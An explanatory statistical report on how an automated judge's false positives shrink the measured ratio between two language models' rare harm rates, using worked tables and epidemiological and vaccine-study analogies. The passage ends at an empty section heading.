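# How a judge's false positives shrink the ratio between two models' rare harm rates

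## How a judge's false positives enter a measured harm rate

The harm rate of a language model is the share of its outputs that are harmful. To measure it, an evaluator defines harm (for example, as instructions for making a weapon or encouragement to self-harm), runs the model on a set of prompts, and divides the number of outputs that meet the definition by the total. The result is specific to that model and those prompts. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI cautions that the error rates from its deliberately hard tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

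A harm rate of 0.1% means an expected one harmful output in a thousand. The ratio of two models' harm rates is meant to show how many times safer one model is than the other. OpenAI, for example, estimated that its updated model fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often than before, so the old rate was roughly three to five times the new one.

Researchers usually measure both models' harm rates with an automated judge, a program that labels each output harmful or harmless. When harm is rare, the judge can wrongly label more harmless outputs as harmful than it correctly identifies harmful ones, so two models with very different true rates can have similar measured rates.

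Evaluators use judges anyway because finding rare harm takes a lot of reading. At a true rate of 0.1%, finding a hundred harmful outputs means reading about 100,000. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls human verification of every item infeasible where models generate both the questions and the answers in bulk. Pinterest faces the same task with posts on its platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a language model did most of the company's labelling, labels arrived about 15 times sooner and cost less than a tenth as much, at comparable quality. Fewer people also had to look at disturbing material.

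### Four counts

In this report, a judge's label is wrong if it differs from the human reference standard, which consists of the labels that careful human readers give the same outputs, with a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. These labels can also be wrong, and the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Suppose a model has produced 100,000 outputs, and human readers have checked them all and found 100 harmful. A judge has labelled the same outputs. Each output falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the readers found it harmful and whether the judge did.

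| | Judge flags it | Judge leaves it unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful by the human standard | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless by the human standard | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The true harm rate π is the share of outputs that are harmful by the human standard, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The observed harm rate p is the share that the judge flags, here 1,089 in 100,000, or 1.089%.

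The top row gives the judge's sensitivity (Se), the share of truly harmful outputs that it flags. Here that is 90 out of 100, or 0.9. Machine-learning papers often call sensitivity "recall".

In the row of harmless outputs, the judge leaves 98,901 of 99,900 unflagged and flags the other 999. Specificity (Sp) is the share of truly harmless outputs that the judge leaves unflagged, here 99%. The false-positive rate (f) is the share that it flags, here 1%. The two always add up to one, so f = 1 − Sp.

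Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly harmful, so it is calculated from the first column instead of a row. Here it is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, which means about eleven of every twelve flags are wrong.

Published papers do not always use these denominators. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of how the tense and language of a request affect model safety, had two safety experts check a judge's labels on 270 responses. It reports a false-positive rate of 3.7%, which is 10 wrong flags divided by all 270 responses, including the harmful ones. The other published figures imply that only about 76 of the responses were harmless by the experts' labels, so the false-positive rate as defined above was about 13%. The judge's precision was 94% on this sample, in which nearly three quarters of the responses were harmful. With the same error rates on a model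 whose true harm rate was 0.1%, the judge's precision would fall below 1%.

Precision depends on both the judge and the particular batch of outputs. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are closer to properties of the judge itself, because each is calculated from only one row of the table and does not depend on how many outputs are in the other. The equation for the observed rate uses them for this reason.

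### The equation for the observed rate

A flag can come about in two ways. Either the output is harmful and the judge catches it, or the output is harmless and the judge flags it by mistake. A share π of outputs is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction Se of those. The remaining share, 1 − π, is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction f of those. Adding the two gives

p = Se·π + f·(1 − π).

With the numbers from the table, the harmful part is 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.09% and the harmless part is 1% × 99.9% = 0.999%. They add up to the measured rate of 1.089%.

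Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms in π gives a form that is easier to read:

p = f + (Se − f)·π.

The expected observed rate is a straight line in π. At π = 0, where the model never produces a harmful output, it equals f, which is the false-positive floor. From there it rises by Se − f for each unit of π. If the judge is at all useful, meaning that Se is larger than f, this slope is positive, so the expected observed rate cannot drop below the floor however safe the model becomes.

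In the example, the floor is 1% and the slope is 0.89. The judge would flag about 1,000 of 100,000 outputs from a model that produced no harmful ones. It flags 1,089 for the model in the table, which produced 100 harmful outputs, so the two models differ by only 89 flags.

Medical researchers have long used this equation to estimate how common a disease is from a diagnostic test that is sometimes wrong. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method for calculating the true rate from the observed one. Chen and colleagues call the equation the "classical misclassification relationship" and point to recent uses in estimating how many people had COVID-19. The same equation applies when the test is a language model. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on certifying that a model's failure rate stays under a limit, applies the second form of the equation to the limit itself.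 With the judge above, a 0.1% limit on the true failure rate becomes a 1.089% limit on the flag rate.

### Why 99% specificity is poor here

A judge that gets 99 out of 100 harmless outputs right is good enough for many purposes. If 10% of a model's 100,000 outputs were harmful, the same judge would flag 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful outputs and 900 of the 90,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be 91%, and the observed harm rate would be 9.9%, close to the true rate of 10%.

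At a true rate of 0.1%, the judge is the same, but there are 999 harmless outputs for every harmful one. A 1% error rate on the harmless outputs therefore produces about 11 times as many flags as a 90% success rate on the harmful ones. This is why it is useful to compare the false-positive rate f with the true harm rate π, and here f is ten times π.

Kucharski, in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, works through a nearly identical case from news monitoring. Language models scan reports for an event that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of having happened, and they are wrong 1% of the time whether or not it happened. Ten out of eleven of their alarms are false. OpenAI similarly notes, in a footnote about its own detection of unsafe conversations, that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If harmful outputs were that rare,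 the judge in the table would correctly flag nine in 100,000 outputs and wrongly flag about a thousand.

Overall accuracy shows the problem even less clearly than specificity does. The judge in the table labels 98,991 of 100,000 outputs correctly, an accuracy of 99.0%, but a judge that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

For half of its flags to be right, the judge could make only about 90 false positives, so it would need a specificity of 99.91%. For nine in ten to be right, it could make only ten and would need a specificity of 99.99%. Dobi and colleagues, writing about Pinterest, likewise calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all flags false. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the measured rate is then 90% too high. Their team therefore tunes its prompts to reduce false positives first, subject to a minimum sensitivity.

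Judges in published work can be much worse than the one in the table. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) describes a judge that labelled 5,000 model responses, 146 of which humans had found harmful. The judge caught 70 of those, missed 76 and wrongly flagged 233 harmless responses, which gives a sensitivity of 0.48 and a false-positive rate of 4.8%. The observed harm rate was 6.1%, more than double the true rate of 2.9%, even though the judge missed over half of the harmful responses. Fewer than one in four flags were correct. The paper attributes 143 of the false positives to alarming words in the response.

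A harm rate counts only outputs that meet a stated definition, which is why Pinterest's team treats borderline false positives as measurement error. These errors may still carry some information. Dobi and colleagues report that false positives at Pinterest are rarely innocent material. Most are close to the policy line, so an inflated rate still partly reflects content that users would rather not see. The same may well be true of some model outputs.

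### Which way the raw rate is wrong

False positives push the observed rate up and missed harm pulls it down. In the example the judge adds 999 flags that should not be there and loses 10 that should, so a true count of 100 becomes 1,089. The general expression for the error is

p − π = f·(1 − π) − (1 − Se)·π.

When π is small, the second term is also small, because the judge can't miss more harm than exists. The first term stays close to f. So at low true rates, false positives outnumber missed harms unless f is tiny.

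Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper from that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, apply the equation to language-model judges and work out where the direction changes. They write about judges that mark answers correct or incorrect, so "correct" takes the place that "harmful" has here, but the algebra is the same. Setting the error to zero and solving for π gives the crossover:

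π = f / (f + 1 − Se).

The raw score is too high on average when the true harm rate is below this crossover, and too low when it is above. The paper's example uses a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which puts the crossover at 75%. For the judge in the table, the crossover is 0.01 / 0.11, or about 9%. On average, that judge overstates the harm rate of any model whose true rate is under 9%, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% gets a measured rate about eleven times as high.

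Collecting more outputs does not correct the measured rate. With 100,000 outputs, the ordinary 95% interval around 1.089% runs from about 1.02% to 1.15%, far above the true rate of 0.1%. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates. Intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time almost never did, except at a few rates. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's errors. To measure those errors, an evaluator needs to estimate Se and f from a calibration set, a smaller batch of outputs labelled by both humans and the judge.

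The upward bias applies to judges with an appreciable false-positive rate, but some judges err the other way by missing harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions over several turns of conversation. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one part of the study it flagged nothing. Without human labels, a 0% rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate. A low measured rate is evidence of a low true rate only if someone has checked that the judge can detect the harm.

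### One judge, two models

To compare two models, the equation is applied to each. The true ratio, R, is the less safe model's true harm rate divided by the safer model's. The observed ratio is the same calculation using observed rates. Compression is the shift in the observed ratio from R towards 1 that the false-positive floor causes.

The worked comparison below assumes that the judge has the same Se and the same f on both models. Lee and colleagues similarly assume that the judge's behaviour given the true label is the same across datasets, arguing that evaluators normally use one judge and one prompt throughout. They add that this assumption could fail if response length, style or type of prompt influences the judge more in one dataset than in another.

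The assumption that Se and f are the same for both models does break in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges grade exam answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and computed Se − f (the slope of the line above) separately for each model. For the better judge, the values in mathematics were close, at 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, but in biology they were 0.18 and 0.53. These were judgments of correctness, not harm, and the size of the gap may not carry over. Still, a judge that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers so much better for one model than for another can distort a comparison in either direction, separately from the effect of any floor. Holding Se and f equal across models removes this complication, so any change in the ratio comes from the false positives alone.

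## A true tenfold difference seen through judges of different quality

Suppose the model in the earlier table, model B, is the safer of two. Its true harm rate π_B is 0.1%, and model A's true harm rate π_A is 1%, so the true ratio R is 10. The judge from that table, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, labels 100,000 outputs from each model.

Model B's observed rate p_B is 1.089%, as before. For model A, the same equation gives

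p_A = 1% + (0.90 − 0.01) × 1% = 1.89%

and 1.89 / 1.089 = 1.74. The true ratio is ten and the observed ratio is less than two.

The measured ratio shrinks because false positives add about a thousand flags to each model's count. The judge correctly flags 900 of model A's outputs and 90 of model B's, which is still a ratio of ten. It also flags 990 harmless outputs from model A and 999 from model B, bringing the totals to 1,890 and 1,089. A reader who took the measured rates at face value would think model B's harm rate was 42% lower than model A's, when it is 90% lower.

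The next table repeats the calculation for judges with the same sensitivity and other false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate f | Specificity | Observed rate, model A | Observed rate, model B | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5.85% | 5.085% | 1.15 |
| 1% | 99% | 1.89% | 1.089% | 1.74 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.395% | 0.5895% | 2.37 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.999% | 0.1899% | 5.26 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.9099% | 0.09999% | 9.10 |
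| 0 | 100% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 10 |

Cutting a judge's false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raises the observed ratio only from 1.15 to 1.74. Most of the recovery comes as f falls to about the safer model's true harm rate and then well below it. Some published judges would do worse than the top row. The one described in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* would shrink this tenfold difference to a ratio of 1.08.

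In the row for f = 0.1%, model A's observed rate is 0.999%, almost exactly its true rate of 1%, because the judge misses 100 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 99 harmless ones. An evaluator who checked the judge on model A alone would find nothing wrong with the rate. For model B, the rate observed with the same judge is nearly double the true rate, so the ratio between the models comes out at about half its true value.

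Epidemiologists have made this calculation for decades. CTSpedia's *Example of Misclassification Bias* reproduces a 1977 figure by Copeland that shows how the observed risk ratio changes as sensitivity and specificity fall, starting from a true ratio of 2 and a 5% risk in the lower-risk group. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* (Moore, Amin and colleagues, 2014) uses the same risks for studies that identify deaths and illnesses by matching names across databases, where a wrong match records an event that never happened. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true ratio of 2 becomes an observed ratio of 1.46.

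### Rarer harm, same judge

Making harm rarer while keeping the judge fixed has much the same effect as using a worse judge. In every case here, f is 1%, the sensitivity is 0.9, and the true ratio is ten.

| True rate, model A | True rate, model B | Observed rate, model A | Observed rate, model B | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9.9% | 1.89% | 5.24 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.89% | 1.089% | 1.74 |
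| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.089% | 1.0089% | 1.08 |

A developer might cut its harm rate tenfold in each of three successive releases, from 10% to 1%, then to 0.1% and then to 0.01%. With this judge, it would measure reductions by factors of 5.24, 1.74 and 1.08. Progress would seem to have stalled, even though each release reduced the true rate by the same factor. For the same reason, the measured ratio between two models will tend to be larger for a common kind of harm than for a rare one, even if the true ratios are equal.

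Moore and colleagues find the same pattern with a far better classifier (sensitivity 0.99, specificity 0.999). A true ratio of 2 comes out as 1.98 when the higher rate is 10%, and as 1.83 when it is 1%. *Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies*, which simulates disease in animal populations, also finds that the error in the risk ratio depends mainly on specificity and on how common the disease is. It describes a specificity over 95% as good to excellent. But the diseases it simulated affected 5% to 20% of the population, and at the harm rates in the first table, a specificity of 95% leaves an observed ratio of 1.15. Medical standards for a good test are therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can compare two very safe models.

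### The formula

One number accounts for both tables. Model A's true rate is R times model B's, so the two observed rates are

p_B = f + (Se − f)·π_B

p_A = f + (Se − f)·R·π_B.

Now divide both lines by (Se − f)·π_B, which is the part of model B's observed rate that lies above the floor. This does not change the ratio between them. The floor f becomes

k = f / ((Se − f)·π_B),

the lines become 1 + k and R + k, and so

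observed ratio = (R + k) / (1 + k).

So k is the floor divided by the amount that the safer model's real harm adds to it. For the judge with f = 1%, the floor is 1% and model B's harm adds 0.089 percentage points, so k is about 11.2. The formula then gives 21.2 / 12.2 = 1.74, as before.

A ratio of 1 means no difference between the models, so it is useful to look at how far a ratio exceeds 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives

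observed ratio − 1 = (R − 1) / (1 + k).

The true excess in the example is 9. With this judge, it shrinks by a factor of 12.2, to 0.74. The fraction of the excess that remains is 1/(1 + k), or about 8% here. For the judges in the first table, from worst to best, this fraction is 1.7%, 8.2%, 15%, 47% and 90%. It does not depend on R, so for a given judge and a given true rate for model B, true ratios of 3 and 30 lose the same proportion of their excess.

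Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give an equivalent formula for medical studies in which an algorithm reads insurance claims to decide who had a disease. They write it in terms of Se/f, which medical statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio. For a judge, this is how many times likelier a harmful output is to get a flag than a harmless one. In the notation used here,

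k = 1 / (π_B·(Se/f − 1)).

So sensitivity and false-positive rate affect the observed ratio only through Se/f, which is 90 for the judge in the example. A judge that catches only 45% of harmful outputs but wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless ones has the same Se/f and would also produce a ratio of 1.74. If a stricter prompt cut sensitivity from 90% to 45% and f from 1% to 0.1%, the observed ratio would rise to 3.79, even though the judge would then miss more than half of harmful outputs. Similarly, Moore and colleagues advise researchers who use linked databases to repeat each analysis with exact matches only, which finds fewer of the true events but produces almost no false ones.

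Ii and colleagues show how much the choice of classifier matters with an example based on three published studies of algorithms for finding heart attacks in administrative records. The algorithms had likelihood ratios of 446, 11.7 and 12.4. If the true risk ratio is 2 and the lower risk is 3%, the first algorithm would give an observed ratio of 1.93 and the other two would give 1.24 and 1.26. They describe the shortfall for the last two as 38% and 37% of the true ratio. But a ratio of 1 means no difference, so about three quarters of the relative difference is lost. All three algorithms had a sensitivity above 80% and differed mainly in specificity, which was 99.8% for the first and about 93% for the others.

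### Precision on the safer model

The surviving share 1/(1 + k) equals (Se − f)·π_B / p_B, the fraction of model B's observed rate that lies above the floor. The judge's precision on model B is Se·π_B / p_B, so the two are almost the same when f is small compared with Se. In the example, the surviving share is 8.2% and the precision is 8.3%. For the judge with f = 5%, they are 1.7% and 1.8%.

Precision is slightly higher than the surviving share because it counts every flagged harmful output as a success. A judge that flagged 1% of outputs at random would also flag 1% of the harmful ones. The surviving share excludes these chance hits because they don't help distinguish the models.

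As a rule of thumb, the observed excess is the true excess multiplied by the judge's precision on the safer model. If one in twelve of model B's flags is correct, about one twelfth of the excess remains. Precision should be measured on model B's flags because precision on model A is 48%, nearly six times as high, and using it would make the compression look much milder than it is. Human reviewers can estimate precision by checking a sample of each model's flags, which is also one way to recover the true ratio.

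### The ceiling

However safe model B is, its expected observed rate cannot fall below f, so the observed ratio cannot exceed p_A / f. With model A at a true rate of 1% and a judge with f = 1%, this limit is 1.89% / 1% = 1.89.

| True ratio | True rate, model B | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.60 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 1.89 |
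| no harm from model B | 0 | 1.89 |

The expected measured ratio rises only from 1.74 for a tenfold improvement to 1.89 for the complete elimination of harm. Even in a large test, chance variation is about as large as that gap. With 100,000 outputs per model, the 95% interval around 1.74 runs from 1.61 to 1.87, which almost reaches the value expected for a hundredfold improvement.

The ceiling depends only on model A's observed rate and the judge's false-positive rate, so an evaluator can calculate it before testing model B. If model A's true rate is 1%, the ceiling is 1.17 for a judge with f = 5%, 2.79 for f = 0.5%, 9.99 for f = 0.1% and 91 for f = 0.01%. A judge with 99.9% specificity (f = 0.1%) therefore could not, on average, show a tenfold difference, even if model B never produced a harmful output.

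The ceiling also explains why large improvements shrink more than small ones when the starting point is the same. In one comparison by Moore and colleagues, lowering specificity from 99.9% to 99% reduces the observed ratio from 1.98 to 1.83 when the true ratio is 2, and from 4.81 to 3.65 when it is 5. Their numbers match a higher rate of 10% in both cases, with a lower rate of 5% for the true ratio of 2 and 2% for the true ratio of 5. The larger ratio shrinks more because its lower rate is closer to the floor set by false positives. Among models compared with the same predecessor, the judge therefore understates the safest model's advantage the most.

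A developer can check for a tenfold reduction by converting that target into an observed rate, much as *Noisy but Valid* does for an absolute limit on failures. Only the 0.89 percentage points of model A's observed rate above the 1% floor should shrink tenfold, so the target for model B is 1% + 0.089% = 1.089%. Dividing model A's whole observed rate by ten would give a target of 0.189%, which is below the floor, so no model could expect to reach it with this judge.

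### How specific the judge has to be

To keep 90% of the excess ratio, 1/(1 + k) must be at least 0.9, so k can be at most 1/9. Putting this into the definition of k and solving for f gives

f ≤ Se·π_B / (9 + π_B),

which is very nearly Se·π_B / 9 when harm is rare. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a true rate of 0.1% for model B, the limit is 0.01%. The judge may wrongly flag one harmless output in 10,000, which is a specificity of 99.99%. At this sensitivity, f can be at most about a tenth of the safer model's true harm rate. If model B's true rate were 0.01%, the judge could make only one false positive in 100,000 harmless outputs. Keeping just half of the excess is much easier, since k can then be as high as 1, and for a true rate of 0.1% an f of about 0.09% is enough.

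The same condition can be checked without knowing the true rate. The floor's share of model B's observed rate is f / p_B, which equals k/(1 + k), or one tenth when k is 1/9. So the observed ratio keeps at least 90% of its excess if f is no more than a tenth of the safer model's observed rate. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest report the raw rate of policy violations until the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of it, and above that they correct for the judge's errors.

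A false-positive rate of 0.01% is hard to achieve, even for people. When Dobi and colleagues compared several labellers with expert judgments on one Pinterest policy, the best language models had false-positive rates 2.7 percentage points below that of a single trained human reviewer. A rate can't be negative, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless posts, 270 times the limit. The posts in such a test are probably harder to judge than average, and most ordinary chatbot outputs are so plainly harmless that a judge would rarely flag them. Still, at a rate this low, human readers' occasional mistakes could outnumber the errors they are meant to measure.

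Showing that a judge meets the limit also requires people to check many outputs. If they check a random sample of harmless outputs and the judge has flagged none of them, they need about 30,000 to conclude with 95% confidence that f is below 0.01%. If the judge has flagged one, they need about 47,000. Dobi and colleagues note that estimating a small f precisely takes many confirmed negatives, and they size their validation samples accordingly. This work undermines part of the case for using a judge, because reading 30,000 of model B's outputs would turn up about 30 harmful ones and measure its harm rate directly, to within roughly a third either way. However, the evaluator can reuse a validated judge on other models, as long as its error rates carry over to them.

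### Missed harm alone leaves the ratio intact

If the judge never flags a harmless output, f is zero and the observed rate is simply Se·π. Then

p_A / p_B = (Se·π_A) / (Se·π_B) = R.

The judge's sensitivity cancels out of the ratio, whatever its value. A judge that caught only one in five harmful outputs would report 0.2% for model A and 0.02% for model B, and the ratio would still be ten.

Cappelleri and Chambers (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, illustrate this for clinical trials that classify patients as having responded to a treatment or not. In their example, the true response rates are 80% and 40%, and with perfect specificity the ratio stays at 2 as sensitivity falls from 100% to 50%. Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* gave similar results. With perfect specificity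 and equal but imperfect sensitivity, the estimates were off by only 1% to 3%, but with a specificity of 0.99 they were always noticeably biased towards no effect. Those simulations measured odds ratios, which compare odds instead of rates. Missed cases distort an odds ratio, but only slightly when the event is rare.

Low sensitivity still distorts the rates themselves. The judge in *Catching One in Five* had a sensitivity of about 0.2. If such a judge reported a 10% defect rate, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the judge's specificity, according to the paper's calculations. Comparing two models with a judge like this could give the right ratio but harm rates that are several times too low. Fewer flags also make the ratio noisier, and if neither model gets any flags, the ratio can't be calculated.

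### What the difference between two rates tells a reader

The floor adds the same amount to both observed rates, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

p_A − p_B = [f + (Se − f)·π_A] − [f + (Se − f)·π_B] = (Se − f)·(π_A − π_B).

In the example, the true difference is 0.9 percentage points and the observed difference is 1.89 − 1.089 = 0.801 points. The observed difference is 0.765 points for the judge with f = 5% and 0.810 for the judge with f = 0.01%. Across the imperfect judges in the first table, the observed ratio ranges from 1.15 to 9.10, but the observed difference varies by about 6%. Most of the error in the observed difference comes from missed harm, because a sensitivity of 0.9 shrinks the difference by a tenth even when f is zero.

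Cappelleri and Chambers show the contrast with data from a trial of sildenafil, the drug sold as Viagra. Each man was counted as having regained normal function or not based on a questionnaire score, which had a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.88. By that measure, 48% of the men on the drug and 14% of those on placebo had responded, a ratio of 3.47 and a difference of 0.34. Correcting for the questionnaire's errors changed the rates to 43% and 2%, which raised the difference modestly to 0.41 and the ratio to 18.84.

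The reason is that, with a specificity of 0.88, false positives alone would produce a rate of 12%, so they could account for nearly all of the 14% observed on placebo. The corrected ratio also changes greatly with small changes in specificity. The same data would give a corrected ratio of about 39 at a specificity of 0.87 and about 13 at 0.89, while the corrected difference would be between 0.40 and 0.41 at either value.

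The difference between the two harm rates is more useful than their ratio for working out how much harm a switch of models would prevent. Moving from model A to model B prevents 900 harmful outputs in every 100,000, and the difference measured by the judge with f = 1% is 801. The ratio alone doesn't give this number, since going from 10% to 1% prevents 9,000 harmful outputs in every 100,000 and going from 0.1% to 0.01% prevents 90, though both are tenfold improvements.

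But a difference is a poor measure of how much harm remains. If model B's true rate were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, it would produce a tenth as many harmful outputs, but the true difference from model A would grow only from 0.9 to 0.99 percentage points. The floor affects the difference so little partly because the difference barely depends on the safer model's exact rate, and a claim of "ten times safer" does depend on that rate. So an evaluator can't replace the ratio with the difference and keep the same claim. The observed difference can also be small when the true ratio is large, for example if model A's own rate is only 0.1%.

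False positives cancel on average when one model's flagged rate is subtracted from the other's, but the random variation in their number does not. If the judge made no false positives, about 600 outputs per model would be enough for the 95% interval around the expected difference to exclude zero. It takes about 1,800 with f = 1% and about 6,800 with f = 5%. The false positives also cancel only if their rate is the same on both models. If the rate were half a percentage point higher on one model, the difference would be wrong by almost half a point, which is more than half of the true gap here.

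### What follows from an observed ratio

Writing r for the observed ratio and solving the compression formula for R gives

R = r + k·(r − 1).

Since k is never negative, the true ratio is at least as large as any observed ratio above 1. If model B's true rate is 0.1%, an observed ratio of 10 corresponds to a true ratio of 11 with a judge whose f is 0.01%, and about 20 with one whose f is 0.1%. False positives of this kind make a developer's improvement look smaller than it is, so they are no reason to dismiss a claim of a large improvement.

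That inference requires the judge's error rates to be the same on both models, and approximate equality may not be enough. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples from epidemiology in which error rates that are only roughly equal between groups can exaggerate a difference. Equal error rates cannot reverse the order of two models on average, because the expected observed rate always rises with the true rate. Lee and colleagues found that raw judge scores sometimes ranked chatbots in a different order from human votes, which suggests that it isn't safe to assume equal error rates.

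The other condition is that sampling noise is small. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) point out in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects* that bias describes the average result over many repetitions of a study. A single study can exaggerate a gap even when bias shrinks it on average. Suppose two models have true harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, and an excellent judge with f = 0.01% labels 1,000 outputs from each. On average, it will flag about nine outputs from the first model and five from the second. But in about 3% of such tests, the observed gap would be tenfold or more, counting those in which the safer model gets no flags. If evaluators run many comparisons and publish the most striking ones, exaggerated gaps like these will be overrepresented.

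An observed ratio near 1 is much harder to interpret, because it can come from two models that differ tenfold or from two that hardly differ. With f = 1% and a sensitivity of 0.9, true rates of 0.1% and 0.01% give an observed ratio of 1.08, and so do true rates of 10.9% and 10%. The two cases can be told apart by how far the observed rates are above the floor. In the second case, the observed rates are about 10.7% and 9.9%, roughly ten times f, so the surviving share is about 90% and the two models really are similar. In the first case, the observed rates are 1.09% and 1.01%, almost entirely false positives, and they would look much the same whether the safer model produced ten harmful outputs in 100,000 or none.

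## Vaccine studies that counted the wrong illnesses

False positives cause the same problem in vaccine studies. These studies report vaccine effectiveness, which is one minus the ratio of the risk of illness in vaccinated people to the risk in unvaccinated people. If a vaccine cuts the risk of a disease from 1% to 0.1%, it is 90% effective, and the true ratio of unvaccinated to vaccinated risk is ten. The unvaccinated group corresponds to model A and the vaccinated group to model B, while the judge corresponds to the test or definition used to identify cases.

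In vaccine studies, the false positives are often people with some other illness. De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, simulated studies of an influenza vaccine that prevents 70% of cases. In their simulation, 15% of unvaccinated children catch influenza, and 30% of children, vaccinated or not, get a similar illness from other germs. If a study with these rates counted both illnesses as influenza, and no child had both, it would record cases in 45% of unvaccinated children and 34.5% of vaccinated ones, so the vaccine would seem to be 23% effective.

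Something similar happened in a real trial of a whooping cough vaccine for adolescents and adults, which CTSpedia uses as a teaching example. Ward and colleagues randomly gave over 2,600 people either this vaccine or one against hepatitis A. They recorded 2,672 coughs that lasted five days or more, with no significant difference between the groups. Only ten cases had laboratory confirmation of whooping cough, nearly all in the control group. Counting only those ten gave an effectiveness of 92%. Counting all coughs could not have revealed the vaccine's effect, because chance alone would make the two totals differ by several dozen. But ten cases give an imprecise estimate. If they had split nine to one between groups of equal size, the 95% interval for effectiveness would run from about 20% to over 99%.

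### In hospital with COVID-19, but not because of it

The Omicron variant of the coronavirus, which appeared in late 2021, spread faster than earlier variants and generally caused milder disease. Many hospital patients therefore tested positive while being treated for something else, such as a broken leg. Hansen (2024), in *Bias in vaccine effectiveness studies of clinically severe outcomes*, works out what happens when a study counts these patients as COVID-19 hospitalisations.

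In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, the vaccine prevents only 20% of infections, but vaccinated people who get infected are one-tenth as likely as unvaccinated people who get infected to need hospital care for COVID-19. In both the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups, 2% of people are in hospital for other reasons.

| | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | |
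| Infected | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
| In hospital because of COVID-19 | 2,000 | 160 | 92% |
| Infected, but in hospital for another reason | 1,960 | 1,597 | 19% |
| Counted as COVID-19 hospitalisations | 3,960 | 1,757 | 55.6% |

The vaccine prevents 92% of the true cases. It also prevents some of the infections that turn a patient with a broken leg into a false case, so the vaccinated group has 19% fewer false cases. About half of the unvaccinated group's cases are true and half are false, so the estimate of 55.6% lies roughly midway between 92% and 19%. Counting the false cases lowers the ratio of the unvaccinated group's case rate to the vaccinated group's from 12.5 to 2.25.

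False positives in the study pull its estimate of effectiveness towards 20%, the protection against infection, because only infected people can become false cases. The study's case count is the number of infected people multiplied by the chance that an infected person is in hospital for any reason. Vaccination cuts the number of infected people by 20%. It also lowers their chance of being in hospital, though only slightly if most of these patients are there for reasons other than the infection. The estimate can therefore approach 20% but cannot fall below it. With two models and a judge, false positives pull the observed ratio towards 1, which would be an effectiveness of zero.

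How far the estimate falls depends mostly on the share of people who are in hospital for other reasons. If that share is 0.1% instead of 2%, the unvaccinated group has 98 false cases instead of 1,960, and the estimate is 88.6%. Hansen thinks a share this low may often be more realistic, especially in a fairly healthy population, so 55.6% is not a typical result.

Making infection rarer does not change the bias, because it removes true and false cases in the same proportion. In another scenario, where the true effectiveness is 95%, the estimate is 87.4%, and it stays there when infection becomes ten times rarer. If infections are instead ten times less likely to lead to hospital, the estimate drops to 81.3%, because only the true cases become rarer. That is about 14 percentage points too low. The vaccine reduces the risk twentyfold, but the estimate implies a reduction by a factor of only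 5.4.

These calculations assume that vaccinated and unvaccinated people are equally likely to be in hospital for other reasons. If people in poor health are more likely to get vaccinated, the estimate is lower still. The scenario in the table would give an effectiveness of about 35% if 3% of vaccinated people were in hospital for other reasons, and about 15% if 4% were. The 15% estimate is below the protection against infection, so the lower limit no longer holds.

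A researcher who knows the rate of unrelated hospital stays can subtract the false cases. Subtracting 2% of each group's infections from its case count leaves 1,960 and 157, which brings the estimate back to 92%. De Smedt and colleagues derive a similar correction and note that it requires an estimate of specificity but not of sensitivity, as long as the errors are the same in both groups.

### When one negative in a hundred tests positive

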